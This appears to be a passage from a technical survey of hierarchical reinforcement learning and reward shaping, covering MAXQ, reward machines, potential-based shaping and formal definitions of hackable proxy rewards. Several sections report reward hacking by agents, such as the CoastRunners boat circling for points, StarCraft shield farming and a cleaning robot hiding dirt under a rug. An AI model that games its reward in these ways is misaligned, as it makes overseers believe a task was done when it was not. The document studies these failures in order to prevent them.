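A designer can also write down the structure of a task directly, without any recordings. The methods differ mainly in how much the designer has to specify, from a bare list of subgoals to a program or automaton that covers the whole task.

### Lists of targets and lists of names

One of the methods that needs the least input from the designer is h-DQN, which Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The designer lists possible goals and provides a test for whether the agent has reached each one, but doesn't specify their order. As in HIRO, a manager picks the goals and a worker learns to reach them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, the goals involve objects on the screen, such as moving the character to a particular object. There are far fewer objects than possible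 screens, so the agent has much less to explore.

Kulkarni's group also tested h-DQN on a chain of six states. The agent starts in state 2, and the episode ends at state 1, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited state 6 and 0.01 if it hasn't. Moving left always works, but moving right works only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. An agent that moves at random reaches state 6 in about one episode in 121, and ordinary Q-learning learned to go straight to state 1. With every state available as a goal, h-DQN earned an average reward of about 0.13 over ten runs. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to go right reaches state 6 only a fifth of the time.

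Listing every state as a subgoal is practical for a six-state chain but not for a video game, where the designer has to choose the right objects. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) reports that other kinds of help also work on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents that used a model of which screens were familiar achieved impressive results, and an agent that learned partly from expert play beat the first level.

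*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) uses an ordered list of subtask names, called a *policy sketch*, which the designer writes for each task. In a crafting game, the sketch for making planks is "get wood, use toolshed", and the one for making sticks is "get wood, use workbench". The designer does not define the subtasks, provide a test for their completion or give them their own rewards.

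Each task comes with a sketch, which is a list of named subtasks such as "get wood" and "use toolshed", and the agent has a separate policy for each name. On every step, the current policy either picks an action or stops and hands over to the next one on the list. The agent is rewarded only at the end of the whole task. When two tasks both include "get wood", they train the same policy, which does best by learning what the tasks have in common, fetching wood. If "get wood" and "use toolshed" only ever appeared together, nothing would determine where one ended and the other began. Training starts with the shortest sketches and adds longer ones once the agent does well enough on all the current tasks.

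Andreas and his co-authors tested sketches in the crafting game, in a maze with keys and doors, and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to follow a narrow, winding cliff. Learning from sketches worked substantially better than discovering options without guidance. In the hardest tasks, which had four or five subtasks, an agent that started without a sketch essentially never found the reward.

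A sketch also fixes the order of subtasks that could be done in any order. Making a bridge takes both iron and wood, but if the sketch puts iron first, the agent has to walk past nearby wood to get the iron.

### Partial programs and subtask trees

In Parr and Russell's *hierarchies of abstract machines* (1998), the designer writes a partial program made of small state machines that call one another. At certain points, called choice states, the program lists several ways to continue, and the agent learns only which one to take.

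*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a program that Parr wrote for a large maze of hallways and intersections with obstacles. At the top level, the agent chooses which direction to take. Within each hallway or intersection, it chooses between two ready-made manoeuvres. One goes forward and follows any wall that blocks the way, and the other takes one step back and five steps sideways. The manoeuvres contain no choices, so the agent only has to learn which direction and which manoeuvre to choose.

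In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, the designer must supply a complete tree of subtasks, specifying when each one ends and which actions or smaller subtasks it may use. The agent learns how to carry out each subtask. In his main example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The task is divided into two subtasks, Get and Put. During Get, the taxi can drive to a location or pick up the passenger, and during Put, it can drive to a location or drop the passenger off. Both use the same Navigate subtask for driving.

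MAXQ splits the value of each choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the current subtask, s is the state, and a is the action or smaller subtask that i calls next. V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs, and C(i, s, a) is the expected reward while completing i after a finishes. The agent stores C for every subtask, but V only for single actions. It works out V for a larger subtask by applying the same equation one level down.

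Suppose the passenger is one move away from the taxi, and the destination is seven moves from the passenger. Every action costs 1, and a delivery earns 20. The agent adds up these stored values:

- The move to the passenger has a V of −1.
- Nothing remains of Navigate after that move, so its C is 0.
- Get still needs the pickup, so its C is −1.
- The whole task still needs seven moves and a drop-off, which cost 8, and then earns 20, so its C is 12.

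The total is 10. Splitting the value this way lets each subtask ignore details that don't affect it. Navigate, for example, depends on where the taxi is going but not on whether the passenger is on board, so what the agent learns on the way to the passenger also applies on the way to the destination.

Dietterich tested MAXQ on a simulated taxi that sometimes slips sideways, with a passenger who sometimes changes destination. Averaged over 100 runs, MAXQ took about 40,000 steps to reach the best policy its tree of subtasks allowed, and ordinary Q-learning took about twice as long to reach the same level. When the subtasks kept track of every detail of the state, MAXQ was slower than Q-learning.

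Ordinary Q-learning eventually overtook MAXQ, because MAXQ's tree of subtasks made the taxi slow to respond when the passenger changed destination. Letting the agent reconsider its subtask after every action fixed this. Sutton's group analysed a similar idea, stopping options early.

In Parr's maze, MAXQ learned about ten times faster than Q-learning, although it stored 52,043 values and Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704. The maze had almost no irrelevant details to ignore, so the gain presumably came from the task tree ruling out some behaviour. But Dietterich also gave MAXQ carefully chosen starting values and a different exploration rule, which may account for part of the gain.

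### The near door and the far door

Because a MAXQ subtask has its own ending, it also needs its own measure of success. Suppose an agent has to leave a room to reach a goal, each move costs 1, and there are two doors:

| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If the subtask's score depends only on leaving the room, the agent picks the near door, which scores −2, over the far door, which scores −4. It then takes 12 moves to reach the goal instead of 7, however long it trains. Such a policy is *recursively optimal*, meaning that each subtask's policy maximizes that subtask's own score, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A *hierarchically optimal* policy gets the highest return that the designer's structure allows, so it uses the far door. It still may not be the best policy overall, as with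 the agent that has to fetch the key when the door is already open.

Parr proved that his learning algorithm for abstract machines finds a hierarchically optimal policy, whereas MAXQ guarantees only a recursively optimal one. A designer can correct the choice of door by adding a *pseudo-reward* of −10 for leaving by the near door and −3 for leaving by the far one. The totals are then −12 for the near door and −7 for the far one, so the agent learns to leave by the far door. As *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains, MAXQ uses the pseudo-reward only to train the subtask's policy. It keeps a second estimate without the pseudo-reward, so the level above still uses the actual reward for leaving the room.

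The difficulty is that the designer has to know what each door leads to. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed starting with guesses, solving the whole task, updating the guesses from the solution and repeating. According to Dietterich, this isn't always faster than solving the task without a hierarchy. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions another solution, giving the subtask the missing information, here the goal's location, as a parameter. But the agent has to learn how to leave the room separately for each goal location. Dietterich prefers to accept recursive optimality at first, because a subtask that doesn't depend on its surroundings is quicker to learn and can be reused anywhere.

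### A reward machine for the key and the door

Designers usually write the reward function as a program that the agent can't inspect. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving the agent access to the function's structure. A *reward machine* is an automaton with a starting state, optional end states, a rule for how events change its state, and a rule for how much reward each change earns. The designer also has to write a labelling function, which detects the events in each step of the agent's experience.

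The key-and-door task needs three machine states and an end state:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent steps on the key | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | Agent enters the doorway | Door open | 0 |
| Door open | Agent reaches the goal | End | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine in the same state and gives no reward. The policy takes the agent's cell and the machine state as input, so the machine state serves as the agent's memory of whether it has the key. If the door is already open in some episodes, and the agent can see this, the designer can add an edge from "no key" straight to "door open" so that the agent can take the shorter route.

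Because the agent knows the machine's rules, it can learn about every machine state from a single step. Suppose it moves between two open cells before it has the key. It would have reached the same cell if it had been carrying the key or if the door had already been open. It can therefore apply the Q-learning rule three times, once for each machine state, using the table to fill in the reward and the next machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method CRM, for *counterfactual experiences for reward machines*. When the agent happens to step towards the door without the key, it also learns where to go once it has the key.

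They prove that Q-learning with CRM still finds the best policy, but the proof assumes that a move has the same effect in every machine state. That assumption fails when the agent walks into the locked door. Without the key, the agent stays where it is, and copying that result to "has key" would suggest that the key doesn't work. The designer has to exclude that move from copying or record the key as part of the agent's ordinary state. With the second option, copies made before the agent finds the key would describe impossible situations, such as the machine being in "has key" while the agent has no key.

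CRM is more useful in one of Toro Icarte's examples, where an agent has to deliver coffee to an office. The agent can walk into the office without coffee. This earns no reward, but CRM's copy of this experience for the state "has coffee" earns a reward of 1, so the agent starts learning how to finish the task before it has found the coffee. In the key-and-door grid, the agent can't reach the goal without the key, so CRM doesn't help it succeed for the first time any sooner.

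The agent can also learn one option for each edge of the machine, with a bonus for triggering the right change of state. This method, HRM, has the near-door problem because each option is learned without regard to what comes after it. Toro Icarte's group compared CRM and HRM on a simulated two-legged robot that had to run back and forth between two points. By the end of training, the robot completed 9 laps per episode with CRM and about 6 with HRM, averaged over 20 runs. With CRM, it learned to slow down before each turning point, but with HRM it arrived at full speed and overshot. Without either method, the same learning algorithm did no better than random after 30 million steps.

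HRM did better than CRM when the robot only had to run forward through a series of points. Rushing to the next point was also a good way to reach the last one, and each point gave the options some reward to learn from. With CRM, the robot reached the end quickly only in some runs, because copying a step to other machine states rarely produced a reward.

The group's grid-world experiments had similar results. In an office with four tasks, CRM quickly learned the best policies in 60 runs, while HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse ones. In the crafting game used to test sketches, the researchers removed any unnecessary ordering, so the agent could fetch iron and wood in either order. Both methods beat ordinary Q-learning by a wider margin in the crafting game than in the office. They also take more computation, because at every step CRM makes one update per machine state and HRM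 makes one per edge.

A designer can also write the task in *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. The key-and-door task becomes "eventually have the key, and after that eventually enter the doorway, and after that eventually reach the goal". The same formula can include rules such as "always stay off the lava". Researchers have partly automated the translation of such languages into reward machines. An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep an unbounded count. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) proposes automata for tasks that involve counting, and reuses experience in much the same way as CRM.

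### Expert maps as advice

MAXQ and abstract machines forbid any behaviour that the designer left out. Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, treat the structure as advice. An expert writes a simplified map of the task and a rule that matches each real situation to a place on the map. The agent then repeats these steps:

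1. A shortest-path algorithm plans a route on the map from the agent's current place to the goal.
2. The policy receives the next place on the route as a subgoal and picks an action.
3. The agent gets extra reward if the action takes it to a place with a shorter remaining route, and loses reward if the remaining route gets longer.
4. If the agent leaves the route, the algorithm plans a new one.

The extra reward is a form of potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policy is best, and the subgoal is only an additional input. Jewett and Saisubramanian use these properties to prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy even with a poor map, as long as the underlying learning algorithm would find it.

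The tests used continuous versions of grid-world tasks, in which the agent had to move itself, and sometimes objects, for hundreds of steps before getting any reward. One map divided the space into cells. A coarser map recorded only which room the agent was in and which objects were near each other. Over five training runs per task, the cell map led to the highest success rates with the least experience. After training on simpler mazes, the agent solved over 90% of mazes with two or three walls without further training. In a delivery task, it succeeded 60% of the time with objects in colours it had never seen.

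An agent with the same extra reward but no subgoals did as well as the agent with subgoals in a fixed U-shaped maze and almost as well in a key-and-door task, but it struggled when the layout varied more. The subgoals therefore seem to matter most for adapting to new layouts. A competing method trained a separate policy for each step on the map. It couldn't run on the tasks with varying layouts because the policies didn't fit in memory.

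The coarse map worked well with the key and door but poorly in the U-shaped maze and in a maze with lava. Both mazes have only one room, so the agent could make a lot of progress that the map didn't show. The proof that a bad map does no permanent harm is of little practical use if the agent doesn't recover within a reasonable amount of training.

The cell map was also unusually accurate because it reproduces the structure of the existing grid game from which Jewett and Saisubramanian built their continuous tasks. They wrote both maps themselves, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with maps from other people.

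### What people leave out

People seem to have good instincts about where to put subgoals. In 2014, Solway and colleagues worked out mathematically the most efficient way to divide a set of tasks into subtasks, and their behavioural experiments suggested that people find such divisions without instruction. On a map with two clusters of places, people tended to choose the place that joined them, which is the kind of bottleneck that graph methods look for. Being a bottleneck doesn't guarantee that a place is a useful subgoal, as Jong's doorway options showed.

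Writing the conditions around a subgoal seems to be harder than choosing it. Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes when defining where a subtask ends. In a two-room example, a natural-seeming definition ends the subtask for the right-hand room when the agent either reaches the goal or leaves the room. If both count as success, the agent takes the nearest exit, often the door it just came through. The subtask for the left-hand room then sends it back, and it goes back and forth forever.

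Parr's maze had a similar problem. A subtask for crossing a hallway could end when the agent entered an intersection, and the easiest way to do this was to step back into the one it had just left. Dietterich had to specify that the agent must enter a different intersection. Both cases are small examples of reward hacking, because the agent passes the subtask's test without making progress. Abstract machines avoid the hallway problem because the agent learns its choices from the reward for the whole task, and stepping back doesn't help it earn that reward. However, the agent then can't learn the subtask once and reuse it without regard to what comes next.

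Designers can also leave out information that the agent needs. In Jewett and Saisubramanian's continuous tasks, a door is thinner than a grid cell, so a simple cell map doesn't record which side of a locked door the agent is on. The planner can then set a subgoal on the far side that the agent can't reach. They fixed this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell. Some inaccuracies remained, and the agent could slip through a partly open door before the map showed it as open.

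Adding a detail to the task can require the designer to rewrite the structure. Dietterich considered giving the taxi a fuel tank, with a penalty of 20 for running out. Predicting that penalty within the Navigate subtask would require tracking the fuel, which would undo much of the benefit of leaving details out of the subtask's state. He proposed that the designer assign the penalty to the top level of the tree, where the agent decides when to refuel. He found this kind of division straightforward in every problem he had studied, but the designer still has to get it right.

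The gains in learning speed don't account for the work of writing the task structure. Andreas and colleagues argue that non-experts can easily write sketches, which is plausible because a sketch is only a list of names. Writing a full subtask tree takes more skill. Dietterich needed three programming tricks to express Parr's maze program in MAXQ, and he still couldn't reproduce the manoeuvre that takes one step back and five sideways, because a MAXQ subtask can't count its own steps. He had to use a target position instead and write another ending condition.

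## Rewarding subgoals without changing the goal

A designer with a list of subgoals can add a bonus for each one to the task's reward and train the agent on the sum. The agent then gets feedback long before it first reaches the goal. But a point of bonus counts as much in the sum as a point of reward for finishing the task.

### Bonuses that pay better than the goal

Suppose again that the agent can drop the key and pick it up two steps later, this time for a bonus of 0.5 per pickup. With γ = 0.95 and no time limit, repeating this forever is worth, counted from the first pickup,

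0.5 + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ⁴ + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.95²) = 5.13

If the agent keeps the key and reaches the goal ten steps later, it gets 0.5 + 0.95¹⁰ = 1.10. A well-trained agent will therefore never go to the goal.

Researchers have run into such loops since the 1990s. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) recounts that the agent learned to ride in small circles and kept collecting reward without arriving. A circle leads away from the goal as much as towards it, so circling gives a net reward only if the reward for approaching is larger than any penalty for moving away. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

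The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), whose account is reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. If the targets had not reappeared, the agent could have collected the lagoon's points only once, so the exploit depended on the environment as much as on the reward.

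Dharna and colleagues also collected newer cases. In a StarCraft II benchmark, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units and their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game *NetHack*, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. The actual goal was to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but this happened too rarely to train on by itself.

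### Paying each bonus only once

Giving the bonus for the key only once per episode stops the agent from looping to collect it again, but the bonus can still change which route is best. The reward also depends on the past, so the agent needs to know whether it has already received the bonus.

Suppose the agent arrives at a fork. One route is unlocked and reaches the goal in 5 steps. The other passes the key after 2 steps and reaches the goal after 12. Discounted back to the step on which the agent arrives at the fork, the direct route is worth 0.95⁵ = 0.774 and the detour 0.95¹² = 0.540. With a one-time bonus of 0.5 for the key, the detour appears to be worth

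0.5 × 0.95² + 0.95¹² = 0.992

The agent learns to fetch a key it doesn't need and takes more than twice as long to reach the goal. With a bonus below about 0.26, the direct route would still have the higher return, but the designer can work out that limit only by knowing both routes. Other choices between routes in the same environment would have different limits.

### A score that cancels out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. The designer assigns each state a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

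F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the score is 0.5 when the agent has the key and 0 when it doesn't. Picking up the key earns 0.95 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.475. Dropping it on the next step earns 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, or −0.475 after discounting by one step. The loop therefore earns 0 in total, however often the agent repeats it.

The same cancellation works for any behaviour. Over an episode of N steps, the extra rewards add up to

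[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀)

The score of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the last state has a score of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same holds if the episode never ends, because γᴺ shrinks to zero. The agent can't change the score of the state it starts from, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

This argument can start from any state, which gives

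Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

for the best achievable returns with shaping (Q′) and without it (Q). The difference doesn't depend on the action, so the best action stays the same. The designer doesn't have to anticipate particular loops or detours for this to hold.

At the fork, the agent still gets 0.475 for picking up the key. It then loses 0.025 on each of the nine steps when it only carries the key, and 0.5 at the goal, where the score returns to 0. After discounting, these amounts cancel, so the detour is worth 0.540 again.

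*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) traces the CoastRunners failure to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. A potential-based version could score each state by the number of targets currently knocked down. The score would fall when a target reappeared, cancelling the reward for the earlier hit, so circling the lagoon to hit the same targets again would earn nothing.

### The conditions on the score

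The original proof covers tasks that never end and tasks with a single fixed end state. Many episodes end in other ways, for example when time runs out. According to Forbes and colleagues, Grzes showed in 2017 that setting the score to 0 whenever an episode ends restores the guarantee. Skipping this step matters at the fork. If the agent keeps its score of 0.5 at the goal because it still holds the key, the detour wins again:

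| Extra reward | Direct route | Detour for the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | 0.540 |
| One-time bonus of 0.5 | 0.774 | 0.992 |
| Shaping, score 0 at the end | 0.774 | 0.540 |
| Shaping, score kept at the end | 0.774 | 0.797 |

The γ in the formula must also be the discount factor used for the return. If the formula omitted γ, picking up the key would give a reward of 0.5, and dropping it one step later would give a penalty of 0.5, or 0.475 after discounting. The agent would then gain 0.025 each round.

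Scores that depend on the action as well as the state need more care, because the shaped value becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a) and the action with the largest shaped value may not be the best one. Wiewiora and colleagues solved this in 2003 by adding Φ(s, a) back when the agent chooses an action. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any ordinary reward function into such a potential. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this method protects only the first action of a trajectory. Their own method, PIES, gradually reduces the extra reward to zero during training, so the agent trains partly without its help.

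Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that scores can change over time without changing the goal, provided that the agent gives up the same score on leaving a state that it received on entering. A learned score can easily violate this condition. For example, a network might give a state a score of 0.5 when the agent enters it, then lower the score to 0.3 in an update before the agent leaves. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent received 0.95 × 0.5 but gives up only 0.95 × 0.3, discounted to the same step, so it keeps 0.19. Storing the score at each visit and using that number on the next step avoids the problem. Learned progress scores such as MiRA's, which the next section covers, can have the same problem.

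### Which score to use

Any score that meets these conditions, even a useless one, leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and his co-authors suggested using each state's optimal value as the score. In the key-and-door grid, that value is 0.36 after one move along the best route. From there, the next correct move earns a shaped reward of 0, walking into the wall earns −0.018, and going back earns −0.035. The agent therefore only has to look one step ahead to choose correctly.

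A designer who knew these values would have no need to train the agent, so the score is an estimate. It might be the distance to the goal or the remaining route on a simplified map, as in Jewett and Saisubramanian's method. The score can also come from a reward machine, whose states already track which subgoals the agent has reached. A poor estimate can still slow learning. For example, a high score in a dead end draws the agent in until it learns that it loses the score when it leaves.

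Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping is equivalent to setting the agent's initial value estimates. Shaping can therefore speed up learning without changing what there is to learn, because the agent starts with a better guess and corrects it from experience. Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping with scores that change over time can't generally be replaced by a choice of initial estimates.

### Necessary steps without a reward

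In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) study tasks that require unrewarded subgoals. They define a bottleneck as a minimum cut between the start and the goal, much as Q-Cut does. A bottleneck has *zero-incentive dynamics* if none of the moves in the cut earns more than the usual reward, typically zero. Opening the door in the key-and-door grid is an example.

The first experiment tested whether rare rewards alone make a task hard. In a small grid, 3 of the 101 possible moves led to the goal and earned a reward. Removing up to four unrewarded moves raised the share of rewarded moves, but an agent moving at random then reached the goal less often because the routes to it had become harder to find.

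Their main test used a grid where four agents have to get past three lasers. An agent can safely block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but a laser of another colour kills it. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and dying gives −1. Crossing a laser is necessary but gives no reward. They trained agents with each of five methods for 4 million steps, using 16 random seeds. Two of the methods, MASER and HAVEN, are designed to find and use subgoals, but neither did better than VDN, a standard method for teams of agents without subgoals.

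MASER and HAVEN probably failed without reward shaping because both need some success before they can identify useful subgoals. MASER picks subgoals by their expected return, and HAVEN's manager learns from the task's reward. When Molinghen and Lenaerts added shaping for crossing the lasers, all five methods learned the task.

In a smaller version with two lasers, they delayed the shaping reward by up to four steps after each crossing and ran 30 random seeds. The total number of rewards stayed the same, but the agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner. This suggests rewarding a subgoal as soon as the agent reaches it.

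These results show how much shaping can help an agent that already has the right list of subgoals, but not how to find that list. The guarantee also doesn't hold exactly here, because the score as printed reaches 0 only once every agent has crossed every laser. If an agent dies earlier, the episode ends with a negative score, which adds a penalty. This probably does little harm, because the agents have to cross the lasers anyway.

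### Curiosity bonuses that the agent pays back

Many agents also get an *intrinsic reward*, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which needs no list of subgoals. It can distract an agent much as a subgoal bonus can. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for new screens in *Pokémon Red* and stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing screens that counted as new. Its developer fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

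These bonuses usually depend on the agent's whole history, so a score for each state can't describe them. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, instead pay the bonus as usual and charge the agent for all of it on the last step. Suppose an episode has three steps, with bonuses of 0.2 and 0.1 on the first two. The charge on the last step is

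0.2 / 0.95² + 0.1 / 0.95 = 0.327

which exactly cancels both bonuses after discounting. At any point in the episode, the agent will have to repay all its future bonuses, so they no longer affect which action is best. It also owes for past bonuses, but no action can change those. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on later actions. Empowerment fails this condition, since it measures what the agent could do next.

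The charge is deliberately late, so that early in training the agent follows the bonuses before it has learned to predict the charge. But if bonuses are always positive, the agent may learn that states near the end of an episode are bad, even though it often needs to reach them. A second version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, which keeps the expected charge near zero. The charge can also become very large. At γ = 0.99, a bonus on the first step of a 640-step episode leads to a charge about 600 times its size on the last step.

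In their longer paper, Forbes and colleagues offset each bonus with a deduction after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. They prove that, with a suitable bonus and schedule of deductions, this family of methods can reproduce any potential-based reward that preserves the best policies.

They tested it in a larger key-and-door grid with random layouts, where the agent sees only the area in front of it. The bonus for the n-th visit to a state in an episode was α/n. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, delaying the goal by one step costs at most 0.005, while a second visit to the same state earns 0.0125. The ordinary bonus therefore rewards the agent for wasting time. The results for this setting were:

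| Treatment of the bonus | Steps until reliable success (millions) | Final average episode length |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Never | 635 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Never | 635 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 | 35.7 |
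| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 | 37.5 |

All six repayment methods leave the task's best policies unchanged, but the agents that used them behaved very differently after training. One never learned the task, and another took about 14 steps longer than most. The theorem describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A ten-step delay seems to be a good compromise in this grid, because the bonus lasts long enough to guide exploration and the agent can still learn that it has no lasting value.

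Repayment helped less when the bonus did little harm. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent doesn't benefit from waiting for a second visit. The agent with the ordinary bonus then succeeded reliably after 1.46 million steps, compared with 1.67 million for the agent with repayment at the end and the average subtracted. The agent without a bonus took 2.95 million steps but had the shortest episodes of all eight agents. Each result appears to come from one training run with 16 copies of the environment, so small differences may be due to chance.

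The earlier paper also tested a grid where the agent has to walk along a cliff without falling off. The bonus came from *random network distillation*, which rewards states where one network fails to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network. Agents didn't reach the goal with the ordinary bonus, or when the plain bonus was taken back at the end. When the average was also subtracted, agents took the shortest route and did as well as agents without a bonus. In a longer version of the grid, where exploration is harder, this last method did better than no bonus over 10 runs, but no agent learned a stable route.

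### A wrong task reward stays wrong

Shaping preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designer starts with, so it does not correct a reward that is a poor proxy for the true objective.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small test of this. A robot on a five-by-five grid can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the proxy reward is the change in that count. The true objective is the number of loads delivered to the bin. Osei added potential-based shaping that rewards the robot for moving closer to the nearest dirt, or to the bin when it is carrying dirt.

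The trained agent reached a sensor reading of 23 out of 24 but delivered nothing. It had covered two of the four patches of dirt. The shaping gave it hints about how to reach the bin, but deliveries did not affect the sensor reading.

Osei then added a penalty of 2 each time the agent covered dirt, and another if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The new agent also reached 23, covered nothing and delivered two loads. But it had trained for longer, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not fully explain the improvement. Osei describes the new agent as free of both exploits, but the paper's count still shows one load that it picked up and never delivered. The experiment used a single fixed layout.

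The penalty works because this environment has an exact accounting rule. By the end of an episode, every patch of dirt that raised the sensor reading has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's hands, so

sensor gain = loads delivered + penalised events

A hard limit on penalised events would therefore guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given sensor gain. Such a limit requires knowing every exploit in advance and detecting each one, which is realistic in a 25-cell grid but much less so in a large environment. Osei notes that the rule also depends on the robot carrying only one load at a time.

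### When a partial list of subtasks is safe

A list of subtasks often has to replace the true objective, because the designer can't measure the whole task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

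where J is a policy's expected return. In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, so an improvement in the proxy never makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
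|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

Leaving the kitchen off the list is safe in the first row because the kitchen is worth no more than either listed room. Leaving off two rooms is unsafe because together they are worth more than the attic. By the same reasoning, the designer can leave one subtask but not two off a list of any length if all subtasks are equally valuable and the agent can do them in any combination.

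An unhackable proxy reward can still omit part of the task. A robot that earns nothing for cleaning the kitchen has no reason to clean it, so it can get the highest possible proxy reward and still leave a third of the work undone. The definition of unhackable only rules out trading away something more valuable for something less valuable.

When subtasks must be completed in a strict order, the list of rewarded subgoals can leave out more of them. In the key-and-door task with a locked door, an agent can complete no steps, get only the key, get the key and open the door, or do both and reach the goal. One-time bonuses of any size for these steps never rank a worse outcome above a better one, though they may produce ties, even if the list leaves out two of the three steps. Once speed matters, the bonuses can rank outcomes wrongly, because a route that reaches the key sooner may reach the goal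 later. The same problem occurs in the fork example, where the agent doesn't need the key at all.

Randomness makes even the first row of the table unsafe. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 90% of the time, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.9. One that cleans the attic 80% of the time and always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy value, 0.8, but a higher true value, 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. The result also holds when only policies close to the best, or close to deterministic, are considered.

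Potential-based shaping passes this strict test. It changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the shaped and original rewards rank all policies the same way. A typical subgoal bonus fails the test because it changes some policies' returns more than others.

The result is less severe for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a small environment. As long as the policies don't all behave alike, at least one proxy is unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly. The proof doesn't show that this proxy would be a natural list of subtasks, or that a designer could find it without already knowing the true reward.

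Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never produce the policies that expose the fault, or if the loss in true reward is tiny. A hackable bonus may therefore work well in practice, depending on which policies the agent tries and how long it trains. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

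## Milestones written and checked by language models

The bonuses and scores in the previous section depend on a list of subgoals written by a person. People use websites for thousands of different tasks, too many for anyone to write a list for each. A language model can write such a list in seconds and check which subgoals the agent has completed. But either the list or the check can be wrong, and the agent then trains on the errors.

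### From choosing skills to writing rewards

SayCan (2022), a robot system from Google, uses a language model to choose among skills the robot already has. The model rates how useful each skill would be for the instruction, and a learned value function estimates the skill's chance of success from the current state. The robot runs the skill with the highest product of these two scores.

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door grid has no key, and someone tells it to enter the next room. The language model might rate "open the door" at 0.6 and "pick up the key" at 0.3. If their chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, multiplying each rating by its chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the agent picks up the key.

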